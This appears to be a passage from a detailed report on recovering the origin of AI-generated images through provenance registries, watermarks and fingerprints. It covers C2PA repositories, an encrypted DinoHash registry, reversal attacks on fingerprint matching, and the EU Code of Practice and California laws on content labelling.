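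This avoids the main weakness of public search engines, because a provider has every image before anyone can post it. Ana's flooded station could be in the records on 3 March, a day before she put it online. The process has four steps:

1. When a generator makes an image, the provider computes a fingerprint of it or adds a watermark containing an identifier, and stores this with a record of the image.
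2. Someone who later finds a copy computes the same kind of fingerprint, or reads the watermark, and sends the result to the registry.
3. The registry looks for the identifier or for the closest stored fingerprints.
4. If it finds a match, it returns the record, or at least confirms that one exists.

Looking up an identifier shows whether the registry holds it, while a fingerprint search returns the nearest candidates, which can include false matches like those measured in laboratory tests. Neither search shows where an image first appeared in public, because the registry contains generated files, not posts.

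### Recovering a lost manifest

The C2PA standard already provides for this kind of search. It uses the term *soft binding* for a watermark or fingerprint that leads back to a manifest, and *hard binding* for the cryptographic hash in the manifest, which matches only the exact file.

According to C2PA's implementation guidance, someone who publishes an image can choose to store a copy of its manifest in an online *manifest repository*. The manifest records the soft binding, so software can find the stored copy after a platform strips the manifest from the file.

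Under C2PA's guidance, software can use a watermark's identifier to retrieve the manifest automatically. Because someone could copy a watermark from one picture to another, the manifest can also contain a fingerprint, which the software compares with that of the picture it is checking. If a picture has neither a manifest nor a watermark, the software can search by fingerprint alone, but C2PA recommends that a person review the result.

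If Ana had used a tool that supports all of this, a fact-checker could read the watermark in Ben's crop, and the repository would return a manifest naming the tool and recording that AI made the picture on 3 March. The fingerprints might not match, because Ben cut into the scene, so the fact-checker would compare the pictures by eye. The hard binding wouldn't match. The manifest would describe Ana's file and contain nothing about Ben's crop or his false caption.

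Under C2PA's specification for the lookup service, software can search by sending only the watermark identifier or fingerprint, or by uploading the whole picture. Either way, the service returns up to ten manifest identifiers by default, and the software then requests the manifests. Uploading is simpler for the user, but a journalist who uploads an unpublished picture reveals it to whoever runs the repository.

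Repositories could also help show that real photographs are not AI-generated. The guidance allows publishers to add manifests for pictures that predate C2PA, so a newspaper could register its archive. A search for a picture from 2004 might then return the newspaper's signed account of who took it and when. The signature would show that the account came from the newspaper, but not that it was accurate.

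### How widely fingerprint recovery is available

Adobe runs a working lookup service as part of the system it calls Durable Content Credentials. Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* explains how developers use the service. They first read the image's TrustMark, an open watermark that Adobe developed. They then upload the image with the watermark identifier as a hint, and name the fingerprint method the service should use. The service returns the identifiers of matching manifests, and the developer can download those manifests or open them on Adobe's website.

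Developers need an access key. Each match has a field for a similarity score, but that field is empty in Adobe's example, so users may have to judge matches by eye. The documentation doesn't give the number of stored manifests or the share of searches that succeed.

C2PA keeps an official list of soft-binding methods, which gives a rough idea of how many companies are building such systems. In late October 2026 it had 57 entries, of which 48 were watermarks and nine fingerprints. Only five of the fingerprints work on images, and one of those is SHA-256, an ordinary cryptographic hash that can find only exact copies.

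Nine entries include the address of a lookup service. One of these is a demonstration that signs its manifests with test certificates. Trufo, a provenance company, has the only entry that combines a lookup address with an image fingerprint designed to survive alterations. The list undercounts working services, since Adobe has one but its entries give no address. But an entry shows only that somebody registered a method, and there may be few manifests to recover with it. So there is a standard for recovery by fingerprint, and a few companies offer it as a product, but none of the journalists in the cases above solved a case with it.

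The list also lacks SynthID, so software that finds a SynthID mark has no standard way to look up a manifest. OpenAI's public checker doesn't appear to have a private way either, since its watermark results may omit the model and the time of generation, which a stored manifest could supply.

### OpenAI's search of its own output

A provider can also search its own records privately, without a common standard. *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), which OpenAI published when it released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September, stated that the company had internal reverse-image and audio search tools that could trace videos to Sora "with high accuracy". These tools built on earlier systems for ChatGPT images and the first version of Sora, so OpenAI could probably already search for pictures like Ana's.

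OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* more cautiously describes internal tools that "help assess" whether the company's products created a video or audio clip.

OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) repeated the stronger claim on 23 March. It doesn't explain how the search works, how long OpenAI keeps the records, or how the company measured accuracy. On 26 April, OpenAI withdrew Sora. The company's main post on provenance, published in May and last updated in October, covers manifests, watermarks and the public checker but not internal search. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI still runs the search. The company would have reason to, since old Sora videos still circulate and it continues to generate images.

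The public can't run this search with OpenAI's checker. OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images* explains that the checker looks for marks in the uploaded file. It returns no result for a picture that has lost its marks, even if the original is in OpenAI's records.

ChatGPT apparently couldn't use the search either. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested ChatGPT and two other chatbots on Sora videos for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The chatbots failed to recognise videos without a visible watermark in 78% to 95% of prompts. ChatGPT would have recognised more of them with access to the internal search, unless that search was much less accurate than OpenAI had stated.

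A private search lets the provider compare a query with the original files instead of short fingerprints. It may also let the provider link a match to an account, which no public registry in these designs does. But outsiders can't check the answer. A provider has an interest in the result when people ask whether its product made a harmful picture, and a journalist who receives a "no" can't tell whether the search was thorough.

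### DinoHash's encrypted registry

Singhi and colleagues designed a registry that outsiders could query without anyone seeing its contents. They worry that a leaked fingerprint could let someone reconstruct part of the prompt behind an image, and prompts can contain personal information. People who search may also want to keep their images private.

The design uses *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer do calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. Several organisations each hold part of the decryption key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to decrypt anything. In the simplest version, a provider and a regulator hold one part each. A search then works as follows:

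1. The two organisations combine their public keys into one shared encryption key.
2. The provider computes the DinoHash of each new image, encrypts it with the shared key, signs it and adds it to the registry.
3. Someone with a suspicious picture computes its hash on their own device, encrypts it with the same key and sends it to the registry.
4. The server compares the encrypted query with every encrypted entry and counts the bits that differ. For each entry it produces an encrypted 1 if the count is below a threshold, or an encrypted 0 if it isn't.
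5. The server combines these into a single encrypted answer, which is 1 if any entry matched.
6. The provider and the regulator decrypt the answer together.

Both hashes stay hidden from the server, as does whether it found a match. Neither organisation can read the registry alone, although they could if they colluded. If either goes offline or refuses to cooperate, nobody gets an answer.

This secrecy makes the result less useful. The full design is meant to return the most likely sources of an image, but the prototype returns only yes or no. If ten providers shared a registry, a "yes" wouldn't show which of them had made the image, or when.

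The prototype is also very slow. On a server with 56 virtual processors, comparing the query with one entry took 137 milliseconds on average. At that speed, searching a registry of 1,000 images would take over two minutes, a million images about 38 hours, and 100 billion more than 400 years. Ordinary systems use approximate search to go faster, but doing so with homomorphic encryption means giving up some privacy.

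Singhi and colleagues point out that many untrusted computers could share the work, since none of them could decrypt the data. Even so, searching a million images in ten seconds would take about 13,700 of these servers. The researchers accept that the method may not be practical at scale.

The example threshold of at most 8 differing bits out of 96 would also miss many altered copies. A copy that kept 85% of its bits would differ from the original in about 14, too many to match.

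They also outline a faster alternative that splits each hash into pieces and stores each piece in a different database, so that no single database reveals the whole hash. Anyone who searches must first prove that they have an image with the hash they are searching for, without showing the image. This would stop people from probing the registry with invented hashes. The databases could also publish a proof that their answer was correct. Such a proof is feasible for a match, but it takes a lot of computation for a "no", the answer outsiders have most reason to doubt, because it has to cover every entry.

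### When nothing matches

Singhi and colleagues' system falls back on a classifier that judges the picture by its appearance. They tested several versions on images from four commercial generators, each time with equal numbers of real photographs. The best version was right 78.0% of the time on average, against 62.2% for the best earlier method they compared it with. Accuracy varied widely between generators:

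| Generator | Accuracy of the best version |
|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 98.0% |
| Midjourney v5 | 80.4% |
| Adobe Firefly | 75.4% |
| DALL-E 2 | 58.4% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the classifier was of little use for DALL-E 2. All the AI-generated images used to train the classifier came from a different generator, Stable Diffusion XL. A classifier used as a fallback for a registry will often face this problem, because the images missing from a registry tend to come from generators that don't take part, and the classifier's developers may not have examples from those generators.

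Microsoft's researchers have had better results with private detectors. Young and colleagues give a rough estimate of 95% accuracy on images from known generators when nobody has tried to fool the detector. They add that pictures AI has partly redrawn or extended are harder to detect. In research they cite, publicly available detectors had a precision below 70% on difficult test images, so over 30% of the pictures they flagged were real.

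An investigator can also test whether a particular model could have produced the picture. Many generators work on a compressed version of an image, which a *decoder* then turns into pixels. The investigator searches for the compressed version that decodes to the closest copy of the suspicious picture, then measures the remaining difference. If the model made the picture, a nearly perfect copy should exist.

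Suppose the remaining difference is 0.2% for model A and 1.9% for model B. If images known to come from A usually leave a difference of 0.1% to 0.4%, the result points to A. The investigator needs a list of candidate models that includes the right one, a copy of each model, and images known to come from each.

The test has several weaknesses:

- Cropping and compression introduce differences that no decoder reproduces, so a copy like Ben's could fail the test even for the right model.
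- Customised versions of an open-weight model often share a decoder, and the test can't distinguish between them.
- A very good decoder can also reproduce real photographs almost perfectly, so a small difference doesn't prove that AI made a picture.
- Only the provider can run the test on a model it keeps private.

It is most useful for open-weight models, because investigators can get copies of them, and images made with them are the least likely to be in a registry.

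A provider that has kept prompts could search them for "flooded railway station", then regenerate each matching image from the same prompt, model version and random starting noise. A result almost identical to the suspicious picture would be strong evidence of which request had produced it. This would work only if the provider had kept all three and the model gave the same output when run again.

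### Which images would be in the records

Nothing forces people who run open-weight models themselves to register what they make, which is the largest gap in all three designs.

Even so, registries at a few companies could cover many of the fakes that fact-checkers investigate. In seven of the eight cases in the previous section, the generator belonged to Microsoft, Google or OpenAI. This probably overstates these companies' share, because fact-checkers can more easily settle a case when the picture has a large provider's watermark. The share could also fall if people learned that the companies kept searchable records.

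Under C2PA's design, creators decide whether to store a manifest. The guidance also recommends letting them remove manifests later or choose which ones the public can search. This protects a photographer who doesn't want to publish their location, but it also lets someone who made a fake withdraw the evidence. A provider that registered every image automatically would close this gap but reduce users' privacy.

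Fingerprints take up little space, but Young and colleagues recommend that a person check each possible match, which requires a stored picture. At 20 kilobytes each, thumbnails of 100 billion images would take up two petabytes, over 1,600 times as much space as the images' 96-bit DinoHash codes.

Deleting the pictures also makes it difficult to change fingerprint methods. Young and colleagues note that an old fingerprint can't be converted into a new kind without the image, and warn that a provider may therefore be unable to move its database to a better method. For example, a provider that had kept only 96-bit DinoHash codes couldn't upgrade its old entries to the newer 512-bit version.

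Privacy rules may force providers to delete records before anyone needs them. Singhi and colleagues wrote that services such as DALL-E had to delete user data within 30 days unless the provider removed identifying details or needed the data for legal or security reasons. AbKa posted her Rafah picture more than three months before a version went viral, so the record would have been gone under a 30-day limit. Providers might be allowed to keep a fingerprint with no link to an account. That could still show which system made the picture, but it wouldn't help identify the person who asked for it.

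### Who can search, and in how many places

Young and colleagues would show the public only results that software can confirm with high confidence, and give less certain evidence, such as fingerprint matches, to forensic investigators. Trained investigators are less likely to mistake a lookalike for a copy. But somebody has to decide who counts as an investigator, and a small newsroom or a person falsely accused of faking a photograph might not qualify.

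A fact-checker usually doesn't know which registry to search. Fingerprints made with different methods can't be compared, so the fact-checker's software would have to compute a separate fingerprint for each method. Searching many registries also increases the risk of a false match. If 20 registries each wrongly reported a match in 1% of searches for unregistered pictures, and their errors were independent, about 18% of such searches would produce at least one false match.

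Watermarks can point to the right place more precisely. C2PA describes a directory that would link each watermark identifier to the repository holding the manifest. Content Authenticity Initiative documentation explains another option, in which TrustMark acts as a "signpost". It carries a number from C2PA's official list instead of its own identifier. The number indicates which other watermark is in the picture, and so which decoder to run. SynthID isn't on the list, so a signpost can't indicate it.

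Young and colleagues leave open whether manifest repositories should be combined into one central collection or kept separate. A central collection would be easier to search, but its operator could gain access to records from many companies at once. Separate repositories would avoid giving one operator that access, but a complete search would require a response from every operator.

### Hash lists for abusive images

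Platforms already share fingerprints on a large scale to find child sexual abuse images. Child-protection organisations, including the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States, keep lists of fingerprints of known images. Participating companies fingerprint users' uploads with software such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA and compare the results with these lists. When they find a match, they can block the image and report it.

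A similar service, StopNCII, helps adults when someone has shared or threatened to share their intimate images. It computes an image's fingerprint on the user's own device, so the user can ask platforms to block the image without sending it to anyone.

These systems show that competing platforms can agree on a fingerprint method and act on each other's entries. But their task is easier than that of a registry of generated images. An image goes on the list after somebody has found or reported it, so the list can include the output of open-weight models as well as photographs. The lists are also far smaller. At the same matching threshold, searching ten million fingerprints would produce one ten-thousandth as many false matches as searching 100 billion.

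These lists also have a different purpose, which is to tell a platform whether an upload is a copy of a listed image. The platform can block that copy without knowing who made the image, which camera or generator produced it, or where it first appeared. Fact-checkers could use a similar list to find reposts of a fake they had already exposed, much as Meta did with known misinformation during the pandemic. It wouldn't help with a fake that nobody had reported yet, or show who had made it. To identify the maker, even the police would need other evidence, such as a provider's account records.

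## Security analysis: whether a match can verify origin

A platform that blocks listed images only needs to detect that an upload is a copy. Software that verifies where a picture came from also has to withstand attempts to produce a false match. In 2025, Young and colleagues at Microsoft worked out which results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints could still be trusted after an attack.

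### Which results count as proof

The researchers assumed that a provider generates and signs every image on its own secure servers, adds a watermark, and stores the manifest and a fingerprint. Software then checks a copy by looking for a manifest in the file, then, if needed, for a watermark that leads to a stored manifest, and finally for a fingerprint that leads to one. Whenever it finds a manifest, it compares the copy's cryptographic hash with the one in the manifest.

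Each step can fail in several ways. A watermark may be missing, for instance, or it may lead to the manifest of a different version of the picture. Young and colleagues listed 60 combinations of results and rated how much confidence each one deserves:

| Confidence | Combinations | What the software finds |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | A manifest whose hash matches the copy, either in the file or through the watermark |
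| Low | 10 | A watermark that leads to a manifest with a different hash |
| Lowest | 18 | A matching fingerprint, but no watermark that leads to a manifest |
| None | 12 | No usable manifest, watermark or fingerprint |

The 20 high-confidence combinations come down to two situations:

- The file contains a valid manifest, and the hash in it matches the file. This covers 16 combinations, because the watermark and fingerprint results then make no difference.
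- The file has no matching manifest of its own, but its watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. This covers the other four.

The researchers reasoned through the combinations without measuring how often each one occurs, so these counts don't mean that a third of images would pass. They expect most files to have no usable provenance until C2PA is more widespread.

In both situations, the proof comes from the exact hash. Nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash, so a match shows that the copy is the file that somebody signed. The watermark only helps the software find the right manifest. If someone had copied the watermark from another picture, the software would find that picture's manifest, and the hashes would differ.

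A fingerprint match tolerates differences, so it can't show that two files are identical. Young and colleagues warn that a small change can alter what a picture means while leaving its fingerprint intact, so they reject fingerprints as a basis for public verification. They still accept them for manual forensics, because an investigator can open the stored picture and look for changes. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* also endorses this use.

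In one case, the ratings are stricter than this reasoning requires. When a fingerprint leads to a manifest whose exact hash matches the file, the researchers still give the result their lowest rating and ask for human review, even though a matching hash proves the same thing however the software found the manifest. This hardly matters in practice, since a registry could look up an exact copy by its hash without the fingerprint.

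Even with a matching hash, readers have to trust the signer and the security of the signer's equipment. The owner of an ordinary computer can modify any program on it, including one that writes manifests. Cloud servers and modern phones offer better protection. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard lets a signing certificate show how secure the signing environment was, but Young and colleagues found no guidance on how platforms should display this.

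Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so it has an interest in concluding that C2PA manifests are the best evidence. But the argument about exact hashes doesn't depend on trusting Microsoft.

### How an edit can discredit a real photograph

In an invented example, Carla photographs a police officer hitting a protester and publishes the picture on 1 May. On 2 May an attacker who wants to discredit it uploads a copy to an AI editing tool and uses it to remove some litter from the pavement. The tool adds a watermark and signs the result, accurately recording that AI edited the picture. The attacker then posts the edited version and invites everyone to check it.

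Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack, a term that covers making real media look synthetic and synthetic media look real. Nothing in the manifest is false. If the checker shows a thumbnail of the original and marks the area that AI changed, readers can see that only the litter is missing. If it reports only that AI "generated or modified" the picture, many will conclude that the beating never happened. Google's detector used similar wording, "made or edited", for the five politicians' pictures that Full Fact investigated.

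An attacker may not need to change anything visible. *AB 2713* (2026), an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes people using a generator "like a copy machine" to get back a real image unaltered except for a watermark.

Carla can answer an attack that relies on a watermark, because her own file doesn't contain one. A fingerprint registry would take away this defence. If the AI company automatically stores a fingerprint of every picture its tool produces, the registry will include one for the edited version of Carla's photograph. That version is almost identical to her original, so a tolerant fingerprint will match both. If Carla submits her untouched file to clear her name, a simple checker will report that it matches an AI image.

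### Why adjusting the threshold doesn't help

The designers of a registry could try to prevent this by demanding a closer match. Let *r* be the number of fingerprint bits that ordinary reposting changes, *e* the number that the AI edit changes, and *t* the largest difference that still counts as a match. To find reposted copies of the edited picture, *t* must be at least *r*. To avoid matching the untouched photograph, *t* must be less than *e*. Both are possible only if

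*r* ≤ *t* < *e*

so the edit has to change the fingerprint more than reposting does. The attacker chooses the edit and can keep it small.

In Hypha's example with a 256-bit PDQ fingerprint, compression changed 2 bits and a slight crop changed 18. If removing the litter changes 6 bits, three possible thresholds give these results:

| Largest difference allowed | Compressed copy of the edited picture (2 bits) | Cropped copy of the edited picture (18 bits) | Carla's untouched photograph (6 bits) |
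|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | Match | Missed | No match |
| 12 bits | Match | Missed | False match |
| 30 bits | Match | Match | False match |

Every threshold that matches the cropped copy also matches Carla's photograph. The strictest threshold excludes her photograph but misses even a slight crop, while the most tolerant one matches both copies and her photograph.

Young and colleagues suggest longer, more detailed fingerprints as a defence against deliberate manipulation. These would be more sensitive to small edits, but also to compression and cropping. Developers might train a fingerprint to be sensitive to redrawn objects but not to cropping. This could help with clean copies, but it couldn't help with a copy so blurred that nobody can tell whether there was litter on the pavement.

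The same tolerance can make a fake look genuine. Suppose a newspaper registers a real photograph of the protest, and someone uses AI to put a small knife in the protester's hand. The knife takes up so little of the picture that the fingerprint still matches. A simple checker would then identify the fake as the newspaper's photograph.

A registry could distinguish Carla's photograph from the edited version more reliably if it also stored a fingerprint of the picture the attacker uploaded. Her file would differ from that fingerprint by 0 bits and from the edited version's by 6, so the software could report which one was closer. Heavy cropping could still hide such a small difference. The provider would also have to keep information about pictures users upload, many of which are private.

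Comparing dates is another defence. The registry entry was made on 2 May, so a copy of Carla's photograph archived on the web on 1 May shows that the scene didn't come from that AI edit. A fact-checker can find such a copy with the tracing methods described earlier. This defence fails if the attacker had the picture before Carla published it, perhaps because she had shared it privately.

A signature from Carla's camera would be stronger. Young and colleagues consider a digital signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real image is fake. They suggest photographers could one day store their manifests in a shared system. A search would then return both Carla's earlier record and the later AI one. They warn that conventional offline cameras are too easy to tamper with for high-confidence results, so the camera would need secure hardware.

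### Other ways to mislead a checker

An attacker may want to attach a false origin to a picture, remove its true one, or overload a checking service at an important moment, such as just before spreading a false story. Young and colleagues find that none of the three methods resists all these attacks.

Someone with a stolen signing certificate could sign a manifest that describes a generated picture as a photograph. Software with an up-to-date list of trusted signers would reject the file only after someone had discovered and reported the theft. Until then, the picture could pass as a high-confidence result.

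Unsigned metadata is easier to falsify because anyone can edit it. Changing the date could make a photograph of a current event look old, or one of an old disaster look recent. The checker that Young and colleagues recommend ignores unsigned metadata for this reason. Some platforms do rely on it. Instagram, for example, reads the Digital Source Type field.

Comparing fingerprints can expose a copied watermark, as C2PA's guidance intends. But an attacker can prevent a true match or cause a false one by altering an image too subtly for people to notice. Someone with access to the registry could also add or delete entries.

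Attackers can study a public detector to learn how to defeat it, so Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as multiple watermarks, before a company opens its detector to everyone. They expect the most capable attackers, including states, to be able to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints even when companies implement them well.

### The case for showing likely matches

Registry builders can fairly reply that exact proof is unavailable for most disputed pictures, because they are screenshots, crops and recompressed copies, like Ben's crop of the flooded station.

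Showing no result can also mislead people, since a reader who checks Ben's post may then take it for a real photograph. If the checker showed a thumbnail of Ana's picture labelled "similar image generated on 3 March", the reader could compare the two and would probably recognise the station. Young and colleagues acknowledge this choice between showing fewer, highly reliable results and showing more, less reliable ones.

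The reply is strongest for pictures made entirely from text, because there is no real photograph that a match could implicate. It is weaker for edited photographs. A thumbnail of the edited version of Carla's picture would look just like her original, and a reader would be unlikely to notice the missing litter. The date would help only a reader who knew when she published hers. A registry that shows likely matches should therefore also show whether the AI system started from an uploaded picture and, if so, what it changed.

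### Who should see a likely match

Both sides can accept that fingerprints find altered copies but don't prove identity. They still have to settle who sees a match, how a checker describes it, and whether missing a fake is worse than discrediting a real photograph.

The audience matters partly because it affects how many matches are wrong. Suppose a registry search finds 60% of generated pictures and wrongly matches 1% of real ones:

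- A newsroom checks 1,000 suspicious pictures, half of them generated. It gets 300 correct matches and 5 false ones, so 98% of its matches are right.
- A platform checks a million ordinary uploads, of which 2% are generated. It gets 12,000 correct matches and 9,800 false ones, so only 55% are right.

The newsroom can also open the stored picture before publishing anything, whereas a platform's users would see an automatic label immediately.

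How sure a checker should be before it shows a match depends on the harm of each error. Let *b* be the harm of leaving a fake unmarked and *c* the harm of wrongly marking a real photograph. If a match has probability *p* of being right, showing it does more good than harm when

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If the two errors are equally harmful, a probability above 50% is enough, and both the platform's and the newsroom's matches qualify. If discrediting a real photograph is nine times as harmful as the other error, the probability must exceed 90%, and only the newsroom's matches qualify.

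No single trade-off between false matches and missed ones suits every picture. Wrongly dismissing evidence of police violence could be much worse than missing one fake celebrity portrait. Attackers also choose their targets, so a registry with a low average error rate could still fail on the photographs that matter most. These risks favour sending likely matches to people who can investigate them, and being much more cautious with automatic public labels.

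Careful wording reduces the harm of a false match. Carla's photograph could accurately be labelled "an AI-edited version of this image exists", but not "this image is AI-generated". Labels can also affect how people see unlabelled pictures. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), the bill's author argues that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content suspect, whether or not either is true. Young and colleagues have a similar worry about real photographs without provenance, such as a witness's pictures of human rights abuses.

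### What the EU's rules decide

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated images in a machine-readable form and make them detectable as AI-generated. According to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, the Act's transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers had until 2 December to mark the output of systems on the market before August.

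The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives providers detailed steps for complying. It is voluntary, as the Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) confirms, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has met its legal duties. For images that can spread online, the Code asks providers to mark them with at least digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark.

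Fingerprinting and logging are optional, and a company can't rely on them alone. Freshfields notes that the first draft, from December 2025, required them "where necessary". Making them optional leaves exact records and watermarks as the main evidence, much as Young and colleagues recommend, while still allowing companies to build registries.

The Code permits those registries only under certain conditions. A company that follows it may fingerprint and log only its own system's output, so it apparently couldn't store a fingerprint of the photograph that Carla's attacker uploaded. It must also let users control what it logs and how long it keeps the data, so someone who made a fake could keep it out of the registry, as with C2PA's manifest repositories. The Code does encourage companies to record in the metadata what kind of edit their system made, such as removing an object, which would help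 readers judge the edited version of Carla's picture.

The Code doesn't specify who should see a fingerprint match. It requires public access to a detector for a system's marks if the public may encounter that system's output. Companies may restrict the results of forensic detectors, which don't need a mark, to verified experts, because the European Commission did not consider these detectors mature enough.

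A detector has to indicate whether its result comes from metadata, a watermark, forensic analysis or another technique, as far as technically feasible. A company therefore shouldn't present a likely match as though it were a signed record. Users can also request a signed copy of the result that includes the time and a hash of the file they checked. This would help a fact-checker prove what the detector had reported if the company later changed the result.

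The Code calls for low error rates but sets no maximum, so companies decide how to balance false positives against false negatives. They have to test their systems on screenshots, crops and photographs of screens, and on attempts to misrepresent a picture's origin by copying or changing its marks.

Under the Code, fact-checkers, news media and independent researchers must have free, unlimited access to detectors. Google's SynthID site bars bulk queries, so a company following the Code would need to offer these groups access that allows them. The Code also encourages rate limits as a defence against attackers, which suggests that companies will need separate access for verified users.

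By 2 February 2027, companies that follow the Code must also make their watermark detectors work together. They can do this in one of several ways:

- a standard method for sending a query to the right detector
- a publicly readable signpost in the image that identifies the detector to use
- a shared detector run by several companies
- another solution that works comparably well

This should spare fact-checkers from trying each company's site in turn. The deadline concerns watermark detection and doesn't require companies to connect their fingerprint registries.

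### California's duties for platforms

The EU Code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata, but California will require it from 1 January 2027 under a law amended by AB 2713, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the law covers social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and stand-alone search engines with more than two million monthly users.

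The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), will require large platforms to detect provenance data, let users inspect it, and show whether the data identifies the content as generated, substantially altered by AI, or captured by a device. As far as technically feasible, platforms must not knowingly strip digital signatures or data about the generating system from content that people upload, share or download. In The Washington Post's upload test, all eight platforms removed the manifest. If platforms comply, repeating the test in 2027 should produce a very different result.

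These duties don't require platforms to keep or display personal information, so the law does little to help identify the person who made an image. Platforms can also ignore data that is neither compliant nor interoperable with a widely adopted standard. Data can meet this condition without being signed. Young and colleagues warned that similar wording in the earlier law could lead platforms to display unsigned metadata that somebody had altered.

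A separate law, SB 1000, changed the duties of companies that run generators and took effect on 30 September. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the law replaced the required "AI detection tool" with a "disclosure verification tool". It also extended the rules to generators with fewer than a million monthly users and dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label. Companies must still include invisible disclosures where technically feasible, and these must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Young and colleagues had already criticised that phrase in the earlier law as technically unachievable.

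SB 1000 partly addresses reversal attacks by excluding minor modifications from what counts as AI alteration. The June version of the bill listed cropping, resizing, sharpening and adjusting colour among these modifications, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If Carla's attacker had only sharpened her picture with AI, the verification tool wouldn't have to report it as altered. Removing litter isn't on that list, so the attack in the example would still work against a tool that gave no details of the edit.

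California will also require camera and phone makers to offer provenance data by default in new devices from 2028. This could give photographers like Carla a signed original, but its value would depend on how well the device protected the signing key.

AB 2713 doesn't make clear whether platforms must look for provenance data stored outside the file. The earlier law covered data "embedded into or attached to" content, and the new text adds data "otherwise associated with" it. A manifest in an online repository could qualify if a watermark in the picture leads to it. A fingerprint match might qualify too, but the law also requires the platform's display to be reliable, which is harder when the match is only probable. Ben's crop will still appear without credentials in January if platforms only have to read what is in the file. If they also have to follow watermarks to stored manifests, a crop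 like his could show its source again, provided the generator's watermark has a lookup service.
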